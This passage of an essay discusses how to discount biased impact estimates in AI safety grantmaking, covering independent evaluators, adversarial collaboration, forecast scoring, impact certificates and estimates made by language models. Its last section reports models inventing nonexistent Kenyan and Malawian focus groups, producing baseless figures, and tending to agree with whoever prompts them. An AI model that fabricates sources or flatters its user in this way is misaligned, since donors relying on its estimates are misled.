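An impact estimate relies on numbers that readers can't check, such as how many students would have entered the field anyway, so it matters who chose them. The objection that discounting for bias judges the arguer and not the argument would be right about a mathematical proof, which a reader can check line by line. The discount should shrink as the reader checks more. If a donor confirms the main counterfactual input from records and interviews, the expected bias in the rest might fall to 0.2, give or take 0.2. The donor would then discount a report of ten times to 2.3 times instead of 1.6.

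Readers have to judge carefully how biased a source is likely to be, because they can choose the expected bias to suit themselves. A donor who dislikes an organisation, for example, can easily find reasons to discount its estimate heavily. One safeguard is to write the discount down before seeing the estimate and apply the same discount to every organisation in a similar position.

Discounting can also penalise disclosure. The discount should apply to any estimator with an interest, disclosed or not, but a reader who doesn't know about the interest has to guess. If half of the sources that disclose nothing have an interest, a report of ten times from one of them should be discounted to about 2.0 times. If the source admits an interest, the figure falls to 1.6. If nine in ten of the silent sources have an interest, the figure without disclosure is 1.7, so a source gains much less by staying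 silent. Most conflicts in AI safety are obvious, since everyone can see when an organisation is judging its own programme. The penalty matters more for hidden ties, such as a friendship or a job application, and a reader who values candour might reasonably overlook a small conflict that someone volunteers.

An estimate with published methods deserves a smaller discount only if somebody uses them to check it. Among the most cited industry-funded clinical trials, 90% of those with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the others. The difference could be chance, but favourable results were common even when the protocol was public.

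The most serious objection to discounting is that it may lead honest people to inflate their estimates. An organisation that honestly reports ten times the benchmark will get credit for only 1.6 times from this donor, half of what a source known to be unbiased would get. To get credit for 3.2 times, it would have to report 48 times. If enough organisations do this, donors will learn to expect more inflation. Suppose they come to expect an overstatement of 1 order of magnitude, give or take 0.6. A report of 48 times will then get credit for only 1.6 times, and an honest report of ten times will get no credit beyond the benchmark.

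Medicine shows no clear sign of such a spiral. The odds of a result below $50,000 were 3.2 times as high with industry funding in the studies up to 2001, and 2.1 times as high in the larger set up to 2021. The samples overlap and the methods differ, so this doesn't prove that the bias fell. But researchers had been publishing evidence of it since at least 1999, and it doesn't seem to have grown sharply. One reason may be that agencies such as NICE have academics produce separate analyses, so a company that exaggerates too much risks an embarrassing comparison.

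AI safety mostly lacks that protection, so a flat discount on every self-estimate is riskier there. A donor can reduce the incentive to inflate by telling applicants in advance which inputs will be discounted and what evidence would remove the discount. An organisation that expects the donor to halve its estimate of counterfactual impact can then spend a week interviewing former students for evidence, instead of doubling another input to compensate.

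## Independent evaluation and who would pay for it

Academics check drug manufacturers' estimates for NICE, but nobody routinely checks the estimates of AI safety organisations. A few people have evaluated some of these organisations from outside, usually on a small budget and with some tie to the people they were judging.

Almost nobody in a field this small is completely independent, so it is more useful to ask in what ways an evaluator falls short of independence. Five questions cover most of the possibilities, and readers can often find the answers.

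| Question | How a bad answer can bias the result |
|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluator? | a harsh report may cost the evaluator the rest of the fee |
| Who picks the subject? | an organisation can offer its best programme for review |
| Who holds the data? | the evaluator sees only what the subject chooses to share |
| Who can edit or block the report? | criticism becomes milder or disappears |
| Where does the evaluator hope to work next? | future clients, employers and funders will read the report |

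Future work is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an evaluator gets a $10,000 fee in advance and expects another $100,000 of work from the same field over the next few years. If a harsh report cost the evaluator a tenth of that later work, the loss would equal the whole fee, even though nobody can take the fee back.

### A call for outside evaluators

A 2021 forum post urged the effective altruism community to pay for outside evaluations and to support the evaluators socially when they were critical. Its model was Jepsen, which publishes tests of how database software fails. The post suggested 13 subjects for evaluation, including 80,000 Hours, Longview, EA Funds and the author's own employer, Rethink Priorities. The author thought Rethink Priorities had a strong culture of internal criticism, but expected staff at any organisation to share blind spots about whether its overall plan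 made sense.

Open Philanthropy was kept off the list because it influences almost everyone's funding. That influence is also a problem for evaluations of the organisations that stayed on. One of them was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $63 million by early 2021. An evaluator who concluded that CSET had achieved little would also be telling Open Philanthropy that it had wasted the money.

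### Reviews without a client

Two reviews from a few months before that post come close to what its author wanted, though neither names a funder. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what came of 23 of the fund's grants, worth $803,650 in total. He searched the web and two discussion sites for each grantee but consulted few people, because involving them would have taken much more effort. He judged that six grants had done better than expected, five as well as expected and three less well than hoped, and that three had failed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received more than a third of the money.

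He described this as a success rate of 30–40%. If doing as well as expected counts as success, his table gives 48% if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. He was at first inclined to treat a missing online record as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. An outsider who relies on public information will tend to underrate people who publish little.

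Sempere excluded five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. That was the right thing to do, but it left about a fifth of the money unreviewed.

The fund had no power over what he published, yet he kept the grant-by-grant version private. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He worried that a public verdict would hurt people who had taken sensible risks, and that a mistaken one would do unfair damage. He published two of the assessments as examples. He rated a grant to Robert Miles for his videos as more successful than expected, and a grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected. He asked the Moscow organiser's permission to publish the second. Without anyone pressuring him, he had given donors the totals but named only grants that were successes.

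Sempere reviewed about a dozen longtermist organisations. His estimate for ALLFED's cause was less favourable than ALLFED's own, but for most of the others he gave no cost-effectiveness figure, only questions and some tentative answers. Several of these answers relied on the people an outside evaluator is supposed to check. He deferred heavily to 80,000 Hours' evaluation of itself. He found CSET's public work thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy, so he took Open Philanthropy's continued funding as a sign that CSET was valuable. This was sensible for someone with little time, but a donor who treats his view and Open Philanthropy's as separate endorsements is counting much of the same judgement twice.

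Independence stops an evaluator from favouring a client, but the evaluator's own tastes can still shape the results, as happened when he relied on his own judgement. He skimmed the research of staff at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and sorted them by whether their work seemed valuable to him. He judged about five valuable, was unsure of four, and classed about 14 as unaligned with his priorities or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective".

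### A camp that paid for its own evaluation

The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, commissioned Arb Research to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin decided that the camp's largest effect was to bring in safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and tried to count them.

Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Removing anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start, which is 1.6% of all 249 participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Holton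 and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5–10%.

The table shows the cost per new researcher for a camp of 100 people. The last column applies the 1.6% figure, which the assessment reports but does not use for its cost estimates.

| Cost of the camp | 10% become researchers | 5% | 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,000 |

The headline figure was $12,000–30,000, a range that excludes the best and worst of the four results for 5% and 10%. The 1.6% is surely too low, since people who ignore a survey may still have changed career. But the 7.9% could easily be too high, because someone with no publications who applies to a research camp may already be on the way into the field, and the assessment had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend.

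Arb also had ties to the camp through its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, who had both attended and had friends in its community. According to the assessment, which discloses these ties, Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into AI safety, and the assessment names him as a typical researcher produced by the camp. His answer hardly affects the headline result, which comes mainly from the publication records, but it is unusual for an evaluator's co-founder to appear in the results as a success.

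The organisers needed a favourable estimate to help them raise money. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, their funding appeal, quoted the $12,000–30,000 figure and warned that they were running out of personal savings and that the camp would probably end without more money. Still, one critic of the camp went too far in dismissing the assessment because the camp had commissioned it. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp. The assessment also contains enough detail for a sceptic to recalculate the result, as in the table.

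The organisers paid for the assessment, but readers did some of the evaluation for free. One objected that the early camps, which met in person, were too different from the later ones to evaluate together. Holton agreed that this was a concern and said it was why he trusted the data from the online camps more. The largest correction also came from a reader, who pointed out that Holton's estimate of 333 research years per $1 million was far too optimistic. Holton cut it to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that figure.

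Another reader asked what the assessment had cost. Holton didn't give a figure, but said Arb would like to do more such assessments and could compare similar programmes better if it evaluated several. He is probably right, but this also means that Arb's likely next clients were other training programmes, whose directors would want to know how Arb had rated the last client.

### An evaluator of funds

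Giving What We Can, the group behind the donation pledge, evaluates the funds and charity evaluators that donors rely on. In 2023 it assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and a Longview fund that also supports AI safety. Townsend (2023) describes the second evaluation in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* and is frank about its weaknesses. Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written the fund's launch announcement and grant reports. The two organisations were also projects of the same legal entity.

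Demand from other organisations influenced the choice to evaluate Longview. When Giving What We Can asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on after a positive review, six named Longview. Longview controlled most of the data. It showed Townsend some or all of its reasoning on six past grants or investigations, and more limited material on the fund's own grants, with some sensitive details removed. He saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not made, so he couldn't say much about how it rejects proposals. The project averaged about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of which went to planning and correspondence.

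Townsend liked what he saw. Longview consulted qualified advisers, considered what would happen without its money, and wrote down the case against its grants. He also found inconsistencies. In one file, the section on the grantees' track records contained nothing negative. Longview made forecasts for some grants but not others, and checked how they had turned out only when it considered a renewal. It also had no set standard for how good a grant had to be. When he raised this, Longview persuaded him that a ranking was enough with so few grants.

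His most useful finding was about his own employer, Giving What We Can, which had written the public grant reports. In nearly every case where he could see Longview's private reasoning, Longview had considered possible downsides that the reports left out. Giving What We Can learned this only because it could compare the private files with the public reports, which no donor could have done.

Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split the money in its own global catastrophic risks fund equally between them, because it found no justifiable reason to prefer either. Townsend thought the Long-Term Future Fund's processes had more room for improvement, but that this didn't make its grants less cost-effective. In the clearest change of practice, Giving What We Can stopped managing the communications of a fund it was evaluating, and Longview took over the grant reports.

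The verdicts also affected where money went. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page lists grants from early 2024 to July 2026 that total a little over $2 million for the two funds. But the verdicts soon became dated. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can listed re-evaluating both funds among its next priorities, but they closed first. According to its *Transformative AI Fund* page, the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, which has different managers and a narrower remit. A new evaluation has to wait until the successor has a track record, most likely in early 2027.

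Giving What We Can claims in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* that nobody had independently evaluated evaluators before its project began. This is not quite right, because Sempere had assessed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants two years earlier. The table compares these evaluations on the five questions.

| Subject | Who paid | Who chose it | Source of data | Who could affect the text | Possible future interest |
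|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2021 | nobody named | Sempere, at a colleague's suggestion | mostly public | Sempere, who withheld most of it | standing in the same small field |
| Longtermist organisations, 2021 | nobody named | Sempere | mostly public | Sempere | the same |
| AI Safety Camp | the camp | the camp | public records and a survey | organisers could comment | contracts with similar programmes |
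| Longview's fund, 2023 | the evaluator | the evaluator, after a survey | mostly Longview | confidentiality agreements | good funds to recommend |

None of them does well in every column, and the evaluator with the fewest ties to its subject also had the least data.

The video ranking by Abramovitch and Chen is the other main attempt. In April 2026, Chen said in Trazzi's thread that an initiative called grantmaking.ai was interested in finding qualified people to do this kind of analysis at scale. That would address a shortage, but donors still need to know who would pay those people and whether they could publish a low score.

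### Objections to evaluating at all

An evaluation is worth paying for if it improves later decisions by more than it costs. As a rough guide,

value of an evaluation = money at stake × chance it changes the decision × share of the money's value gained

If an evaluation of a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and the change would gain half the money's value, the evaluation is worth $2,500. That might pay for a few days' work, which is too little for interviews and a comparison group. With the same assumptions, an evaluation that guides $2 million is worth $100,000. Giving What We Can's 20 researcher-days on the two funds would have cost only $10,000 at $500 a day. It therefore makes more sense to evaluate funds and large organisations than individual small grants, or to review a sample of small grants and apply the lessons to the rest.

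Independent evaluation takes experts' time as well as money. A commenter on *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* thought that detailed evaluations would take a lot of that time and might add little to what grantmakers already know. The commenter was still keen to see a small trial, which seems better than assuming the result. But if only 20 people can judge a line of research, evaluating it takes them away from doing that research.

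Outsiders with less expertise are cheaper, but they end up deferring to insiders. Townsend checked one of Longview's technical grants in some depth and could follow the argument, but he had to take most of its key premises from Longview and its advisers. He could still tell whether Longview had asked the right kind of people and considered objections. An evaluator in this position can reasonably judge a funder's process, but has to rely on other people's opinions of the research's value.

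Confidentiality also keeps some evidence from readers. Longview had to hide some details to protect grantees, and Townsend couldn't pass on much of what he had seen, so donors had to trust his summary. That is still better than trusting Longview alone, provided he had no reason to please it. The other four questions also matter more, because readers can't check the evidence themselves.

Evaluators also tend to measure what they can count, and organisations then produce more of it. Sempere pointed out that many people work on the long-term future because they think the best opportunities there are hard to measure. He estimated the research output of the discussion site LessWrong by treating 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. The 40,000 votes cast in 2020 then came to about 17 researcher-years, from a staff of around six. This did no harm as a quick check on his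 impressions, but if a funder paid LessWrong by that formula, the site would have a reason to promote whatever gets the most votes.

The same could happen with training programmes. Holton and Yagudin had no good way to judge the quality of the research, so they counted people who became researchers. A camp that expects funders to use this count could admit more applicants who were about to publish anyway. Evaluators could limit this by deciding what to measure only after the programme has finished, or by changing the measure from year to year.

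### Who could pay

The organisation under review is the easiest payer to find. It wants to know how it is doing, it can open its records, and a favourable report helps it raise money. It could remove some of the evaluator's incentive to please it by paying in advance, disclosing the fee, and agreeing that the report will be published whatever it concludes. Under that agreement, the organisation could correct factual errors but not change the evaluator's opinions. Some of the incentive would remain, because the evaluator would still want the next contract.

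A large funder such as Coefficient could easily afford evaluations of its grantees, though a harsh public report would embarrass the funder too. An evaluator with one rich client also has little freedom to displease it. The funder could help by committing the money for, say, five years and letting someone else choose which grantees to evaluate. The pressure would return as renewal approached, but some reports would come out before then.

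Small donors have less reason to protect a particular grantee, but it is hard to get them to pay for evaluations. Suppose 200 donors give $1,000 each a year, and a $20,000 evaluation would make their gifts 20% more effective. The evaluation would be worth $40,000 to the group but only $200 to each donor, so nobody would buy it alone. Anyone could read it once it was public, so each donor would rather the others paid. Kniejski's review needed at most $3,000, and its few offers of money came largely from people whose organisations it might have assessed.

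A levy on grants avoids this problem because nobody can leave the payment to others. If every funder in Manifund's 2026 table contributed 0.1% of its grants, the levy would raise about $1.8 million a year, enough for 90 evaluations at $20,000 each. However, evaluators who earn a share of new grants, as at Lightcone Commons, have a reason to say yes to them. A levy based on the previous year's grants would pay evaluators the same amount whatever they decided.

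### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state required many plants to have an annual audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system.

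In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians visited a random sample of the plants soon afterward and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

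The experiment made several changes at once, including random assignment, central payment and repeat visits, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Repeat visits are also the hardest part to copy in AI safety, because a technician can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can measure what a student would have done without a course. Fraud by an evaluator would also be harder to prove, though the evaluations described above show little sign of fraud and more sign of people judging one another kindly.

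Even so, much of the design could carry over. A pool with $400,000 a year could pay for 20 evaluations at $20,000 each. If it drew the subjects at random from 200 organisations, each would face a 10% chance of review every year and a 41% chance of at least one in five years. All 200 would have a reason to keep good records, and none could put forward its best programme for review. The pool would draw an evaluator for each selected organisation, and draw another if the first had worked or had close friends there. In a few cases, a second evaluator could repeat part of the work by checking the accounts and interviewing some of the same former participants.

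Organisations could refuse to take part, so funders would have to make cooperation a condition of their grants. Only a large funder has much power to do that, and Coefficient has the most. If it did so, it could also put its own past grants into the draw, so that it shared the risk with its grantees.

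## Adversarial estimation, forecasts and payment for accuracy

Independent evaluators are scarce, but donors can also use the judgement of people with a stake in the answer, as long as someone with the opposite stake checks it or those people lose something if they are wrong.

### Paying for criticism

In September 2022 GiveWell offered prizes to people who could find faults in its cost-effectiveness models. Arjmand (2022), in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, said the aim was to improve how GiveWell divides its money. Entrants had to propose a change that could materially affect a result. GiveWell received 49 entries, and one of its researchers split them into 100 suggestions and recorded which deserved more work. It paid two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000 and $500 for each of the other 39 entries, for a total of $99,500.

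One winning entry reviewed the model for chlorinating drinking water. GiveWell expected the entry to change the estimate for one water programme by very roughly 5–10%. It expected the contest as a whole to shift some money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity.

A critique from before the contest had a larger effect. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time, whereas GiveWell had treated them as constant. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate for deworming by 10–30%, and thought this change would have influenced $2–8 million of funding. It later gave the Institute $20,000. The Institute also evaluates ways of doing good, so it had some interest in showing that a better-known evaluator was wrong, which is useful in a critic as long as someone else checks the criticism.

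GiveWell was the only official judge in this contest. The water entry proposed including a trial that GiveWell had left out of its evidence on child deaths. GiveWell kept it out because it found the trial's effect implausibly large and because including it would have changed the pooled result a lot. Since the effect was so large, GiveWell gained nothing by excluding the trial, but a less scrupulous organisation could reject an unwelcome trial for the same two reasons.

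In 2023 GiveWell's staff criticised their own models for its four top charities, a practice called red teaming. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, the corrections led GiveWell to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Most of these changes came from checking disease data against more than one source. In Chad, for example, GiveWell's usual source had badly underestimated malaria, and correcting this led to more than $29 million of new funding there.

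One mistake was GiveWell's assumption that 5–10% of children would have bed nets without its campaigns, when surveys and experts suggested 25–30%. The correction cut the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25% but changed no grant. Correcting the trend in vaccination rates raised the estimate for a different programme by 8–20%. The models' length also made some errors hard to see. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* says that the main bed net model ran to 225 lines and attributes at least two errors to complexity.

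The staff seem to have changed more grants than the contest did, perhaps because they knew the data better. But GiveWell estimated both effects itself, and it also rated its own progress on the 14 issues at between 4 and 8 out of 10.

Criticism prizes work best on models whose inputs somebody has measured. A prize for finding faults in the Center for AI Safety's models might have led someone to find the apparent mistake about attendance. It would have done less to improve the estimate of how relevant the attendees' future research would be, because a critic could only have replaced the Center's guess with another guess.

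### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a test or a set of questions together before they know the answers. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Everyone in the worried group was an expert in a relevant field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing in writing and on video calls.

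They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views of the risk by 2100. To measure a crux, a participant estimates the probability of an event, the risk if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and the probability of the event at 20%. The risk falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two risks must average to the original 25%, and they do (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

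| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |

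The worried group's median fell by five percentage points, but this is weak evidence that debate changed minds. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

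Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought more about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

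This suggests that opponents working on an impact estimate should put more effort into agreeing on which inputs they dispute than into agreeing on a number. The two groups' final figures for the risk differ by a factor of almost 170, and any estimate that multiplies the risk by the share a project removes will differ just as much. Averaging the two medians gives 10%, which matches neither group's median. It would be more useful to publish one result for each view of the risk and work on the inputs that better evidence could settle.

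Scientists who have tried the method mostly speak well of it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. About a third had changed their beliefs, a quarter hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people seldom change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better.

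Isch and colleagues acknowledge a selection problem in their survey. They contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Tetlock also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so one of the method's best-known supporters helped assess how much its users like it.

### Separate estimates of the same grants

People who estimate together may agree because they have learned something or because they defer to the most confident person. Recording each person's estimate before discussion makes it easier to see what the discussion changed.

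Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six people to compare nine grants by estimating how many times more good one had done than another, counting only good that would not have happened without the money. The participants read a briefing and then made two sets of estimates. For one set they compared grants in pairs. For the other they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. After seeing both sets, each person gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants.

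The participants often contradicted their own estimates. Five of them used both methods on all nine grants, which gives 45 pairs of 90% intervals, and in 19 of these pairs the two intervals didn't overlap. One person had six of these conflicts and another had only one. At least one interval must be wrong in each conflicting pair, so at least 42% of all pairs contained an error. If the intervals had contained the truth 90% of the time, no more than 20% of pairs would have. Some of the disagreement between evaluators may therefore be noise in each person's answers, unrelated to their interests.

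After the discussion, the estimates were much closer. The top grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, got intervals of 48 to 90, 41 to 124, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. All six include 48 to 54. But the last is wide enough to overlap with almost anything, and the one that starts at −16 includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

Sempere considered the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy. The participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and his briefing contained some of his own opinions, which may have made their estimates more similar. He suggested that a separate group could repeat the exercise without seeing the first group's answers. The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or about 3 to 5 hours per grant. At that rate, one or two people working full-time could cover all the grants he thought the effective altruism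 community made in a year.

For important decisions, Sempere preferred to write out each step by which a grant might help, and he tried this quickly for the Oxford group. He assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He also assumed that the group raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He concluded that the group lowered existential risk by 0.081%, but these inputs give 0.162%. He seems to have multiplied by the original 50% as well as by the five-point gain. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52%. None of these figures is reliable, but readers can find the mistake because he wrote down the steps.

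### Predictions with a date

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says the funder began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gives the example of a staff member who is 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

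Forecasts are usually graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff got 0.217. They were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, although they were overconfident when they said 90% or more. They were much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

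This record is unusually open for a funder, but it has weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Many overdue predictions had to wait for scoring until the grant came up for renewal, and if failed grants come up for renewal less often, their predictions may stay unscored. A reader of the results suggested that the overconfidence may also arise because staff inflate a grant's chance of success to win their managers' approval.

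In AI safety, the outcomes that matter most are the hardest to score.

| Prediction | When someone could score it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The grantee will hire three researchers | after 1 year | payroll |
| An AI company will use the grantee's test before releasing a model | after 2 years | the company's safety report |
| The course will raise the share of applicants who enter safety research | after 2–5 years | careers of people who did and didn't get a place |
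| The grant will lower the risk of catastrophe | never | a second history without the grant |

Vague wording can make even a short-range prediction impossible to score. In one forum discussion, people tried to compare a number of explainer videos with a 5% improvement in American AI policy. A participant pointed out that nobody had defined the 5%, and that any clarification would probably change the answer greatly. Muehlhauser (2019) found the same fault in many old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, as reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

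Estimates based on good data can still be far off. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff discuss a grant that turned out about twice as cost-effective as they had expected. One of them concluded that the estimates GiveWell makes before a grant are "pretty noisy". An earlier review found that a vitamin A grant in Nigeria was much less cost-effective than predicted.

Funders could also pay estimators for accuracy, though this works better for making disinterested estimators careful than for keeping interested ones honest. Suppose a funder pays $4,000 × (1 − squared error) for a prediction about a grant, and the estimator thinks success is 60% likely. The estimator earns $3,040 on average by answering 60% and $2,680 by answering 90%, so exaggerating costs $360. That may be enough to keep an outsider honest. But if the estimator works for the applicant, the grant is worth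 $500,000, and exaggerating raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, the organisation gains $5,000 on average. The maximum payment would have to be more than $55,000 to cancel that gain.

### Selling impact after the fact

An impact certificate gives its owner the credit for a project, and the founder can sell it. Suppose a course costs $50,000, and its founder offers an investor the certificate in return for funding it. In two years, a retroactive funder, who pays for good that people have already done, will judge what the course achieved and make an offer. If the investor expects a 30% chance of selling for $200,000 and otherwise nothing, the certificate is worth $60,000 on average, so the investor funds the course. The founder may still exaggerate, but the investor loses money by believing the exaggeration, and the retroactive funder can look at results rather than rely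 on promises.

In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher on the future of AI, tried this on a small scale by buying certificates for altruistic projects that were already finished. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has run much larger rounds of retroactive funding, mainly for software and other work that benefits its users. In a round that ended in early 2024, about 150 voters divided 30 million of the network's tokens among about 500 of more than 600 candidate projects. Nobody can examine 600 projects carefully, so well-known ones had an advantage. In the next round, voters chose which measurements should count, and a formula divided the money. These trials show that people will pay for past results, but the trials had no separate measure of impact to compare with the payments.

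A buyer who waits two years still has to guess the counterfactual. Investors will fund whatever they expect the buyer to like, so funding in a market with one rich buyer will reflect that buyer's opinions, much as ordinary grants reflect the grantmaker's. The buyer may also have a history with the seller, as Abramovitch did with Trazzi.

Certificates also create a bias towards risky projects, because nobody has to pay for the harm a project does. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing good worth $200,000 or harm worth $300,000. On average it does $50,000 of net harm. But the certificate will sell for either $200,000 or nothing, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and an investor would pay $50,000 for it. This matters in AI safety if harm is often nearly as likely as benefit, as an Open Philanthropy analyst believed. The buyer can refuse to pay for projects that could be expected to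 do net harm when they began, but then someone has to estimate that expected effect.

### Estimates by language models

Language models have no funding at stake, but their estimates may repeat the optimism of people with a stake in the result, whose texts they draw on. This may have happened when Claude ranked Manifund's grants.

From May to September 2025, GiveWell tested AI models as critics of its research. For each of six areas, staff had a model summarise the academic literature, then gave it that summary and GiveWell's research and asked for 20 to 30 possible criticisms. The model then checked which were new and picked the best 15. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that this took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, mostly to read the results. About 85% of the criticisms were misunderstandings or too minor to matter. By December,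 the staff's informal impression was that around 30% were relevant, up from 15%, and newer models may do better.

Some of the useful criticisms concerned bias in a programme's favour. Staff measure malnourished children when they enter treatment, usually at their worst, and again when they leave, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened anyway. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimates. Other output was less reliable. One response raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. Models also generated figures for how much a problem could lower cost-effectiveness, such as 15–25%, without any solid basis.

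One reader then built a system in which some models propose criticisms and others look for evidence. By the reader's own estimate, between 82% and 100% of the system's criticisms were useful, but a commenter on *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* asked whether GiveWell's write-up had leaked into the analysis. GiveWell's trial could have had a similar problem. GiveWell was encouraged when models raised concerns that its staff already had but hadn't shared with them, though the models might have picked these up from something GiveWell had written elsewhere.

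Interested parties can influence a model's estimates even after publication, as a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. A website's owner had used language models to estimate how many lives various donations save. A reader who works at ALLFED pointed out that the estimates left out two outside evaluations of the organization's long-term impact, one of them Sempere's. The owner then had the models produce a long-term estimate for ALLFED.

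The reader also found that the models were inconsistent about which of ALLFED's work had an outside evaluation. When they estimated benefits in this century, they marked down the food pilots because only the policy work had one. When they estimated long-term benefits, they marked down other work because only a food pilot had one. The criticism seems fair, but organisations have little reason to report errors in their favour, so the estimates could drift upwards. The owner was reluctant to let the models process such feedback automatically, because their output tends to agree with whoever is prompting them.

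A donor could test a model for this kind of bias by asking it for the same estimate three times, giving it only an organisation's own documents, then only its critics' documents, then both. If the first estimate is five times the second, the model's estimates mostly reflect the documents it was given. Repeating the test with names removed would show how much the organisation's reputation affects the estimates. It would also be sensible to use models from several companies, since AI companies have a stake in how donors see the groups that evaluate or criticise them.

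### A protocol for one grant

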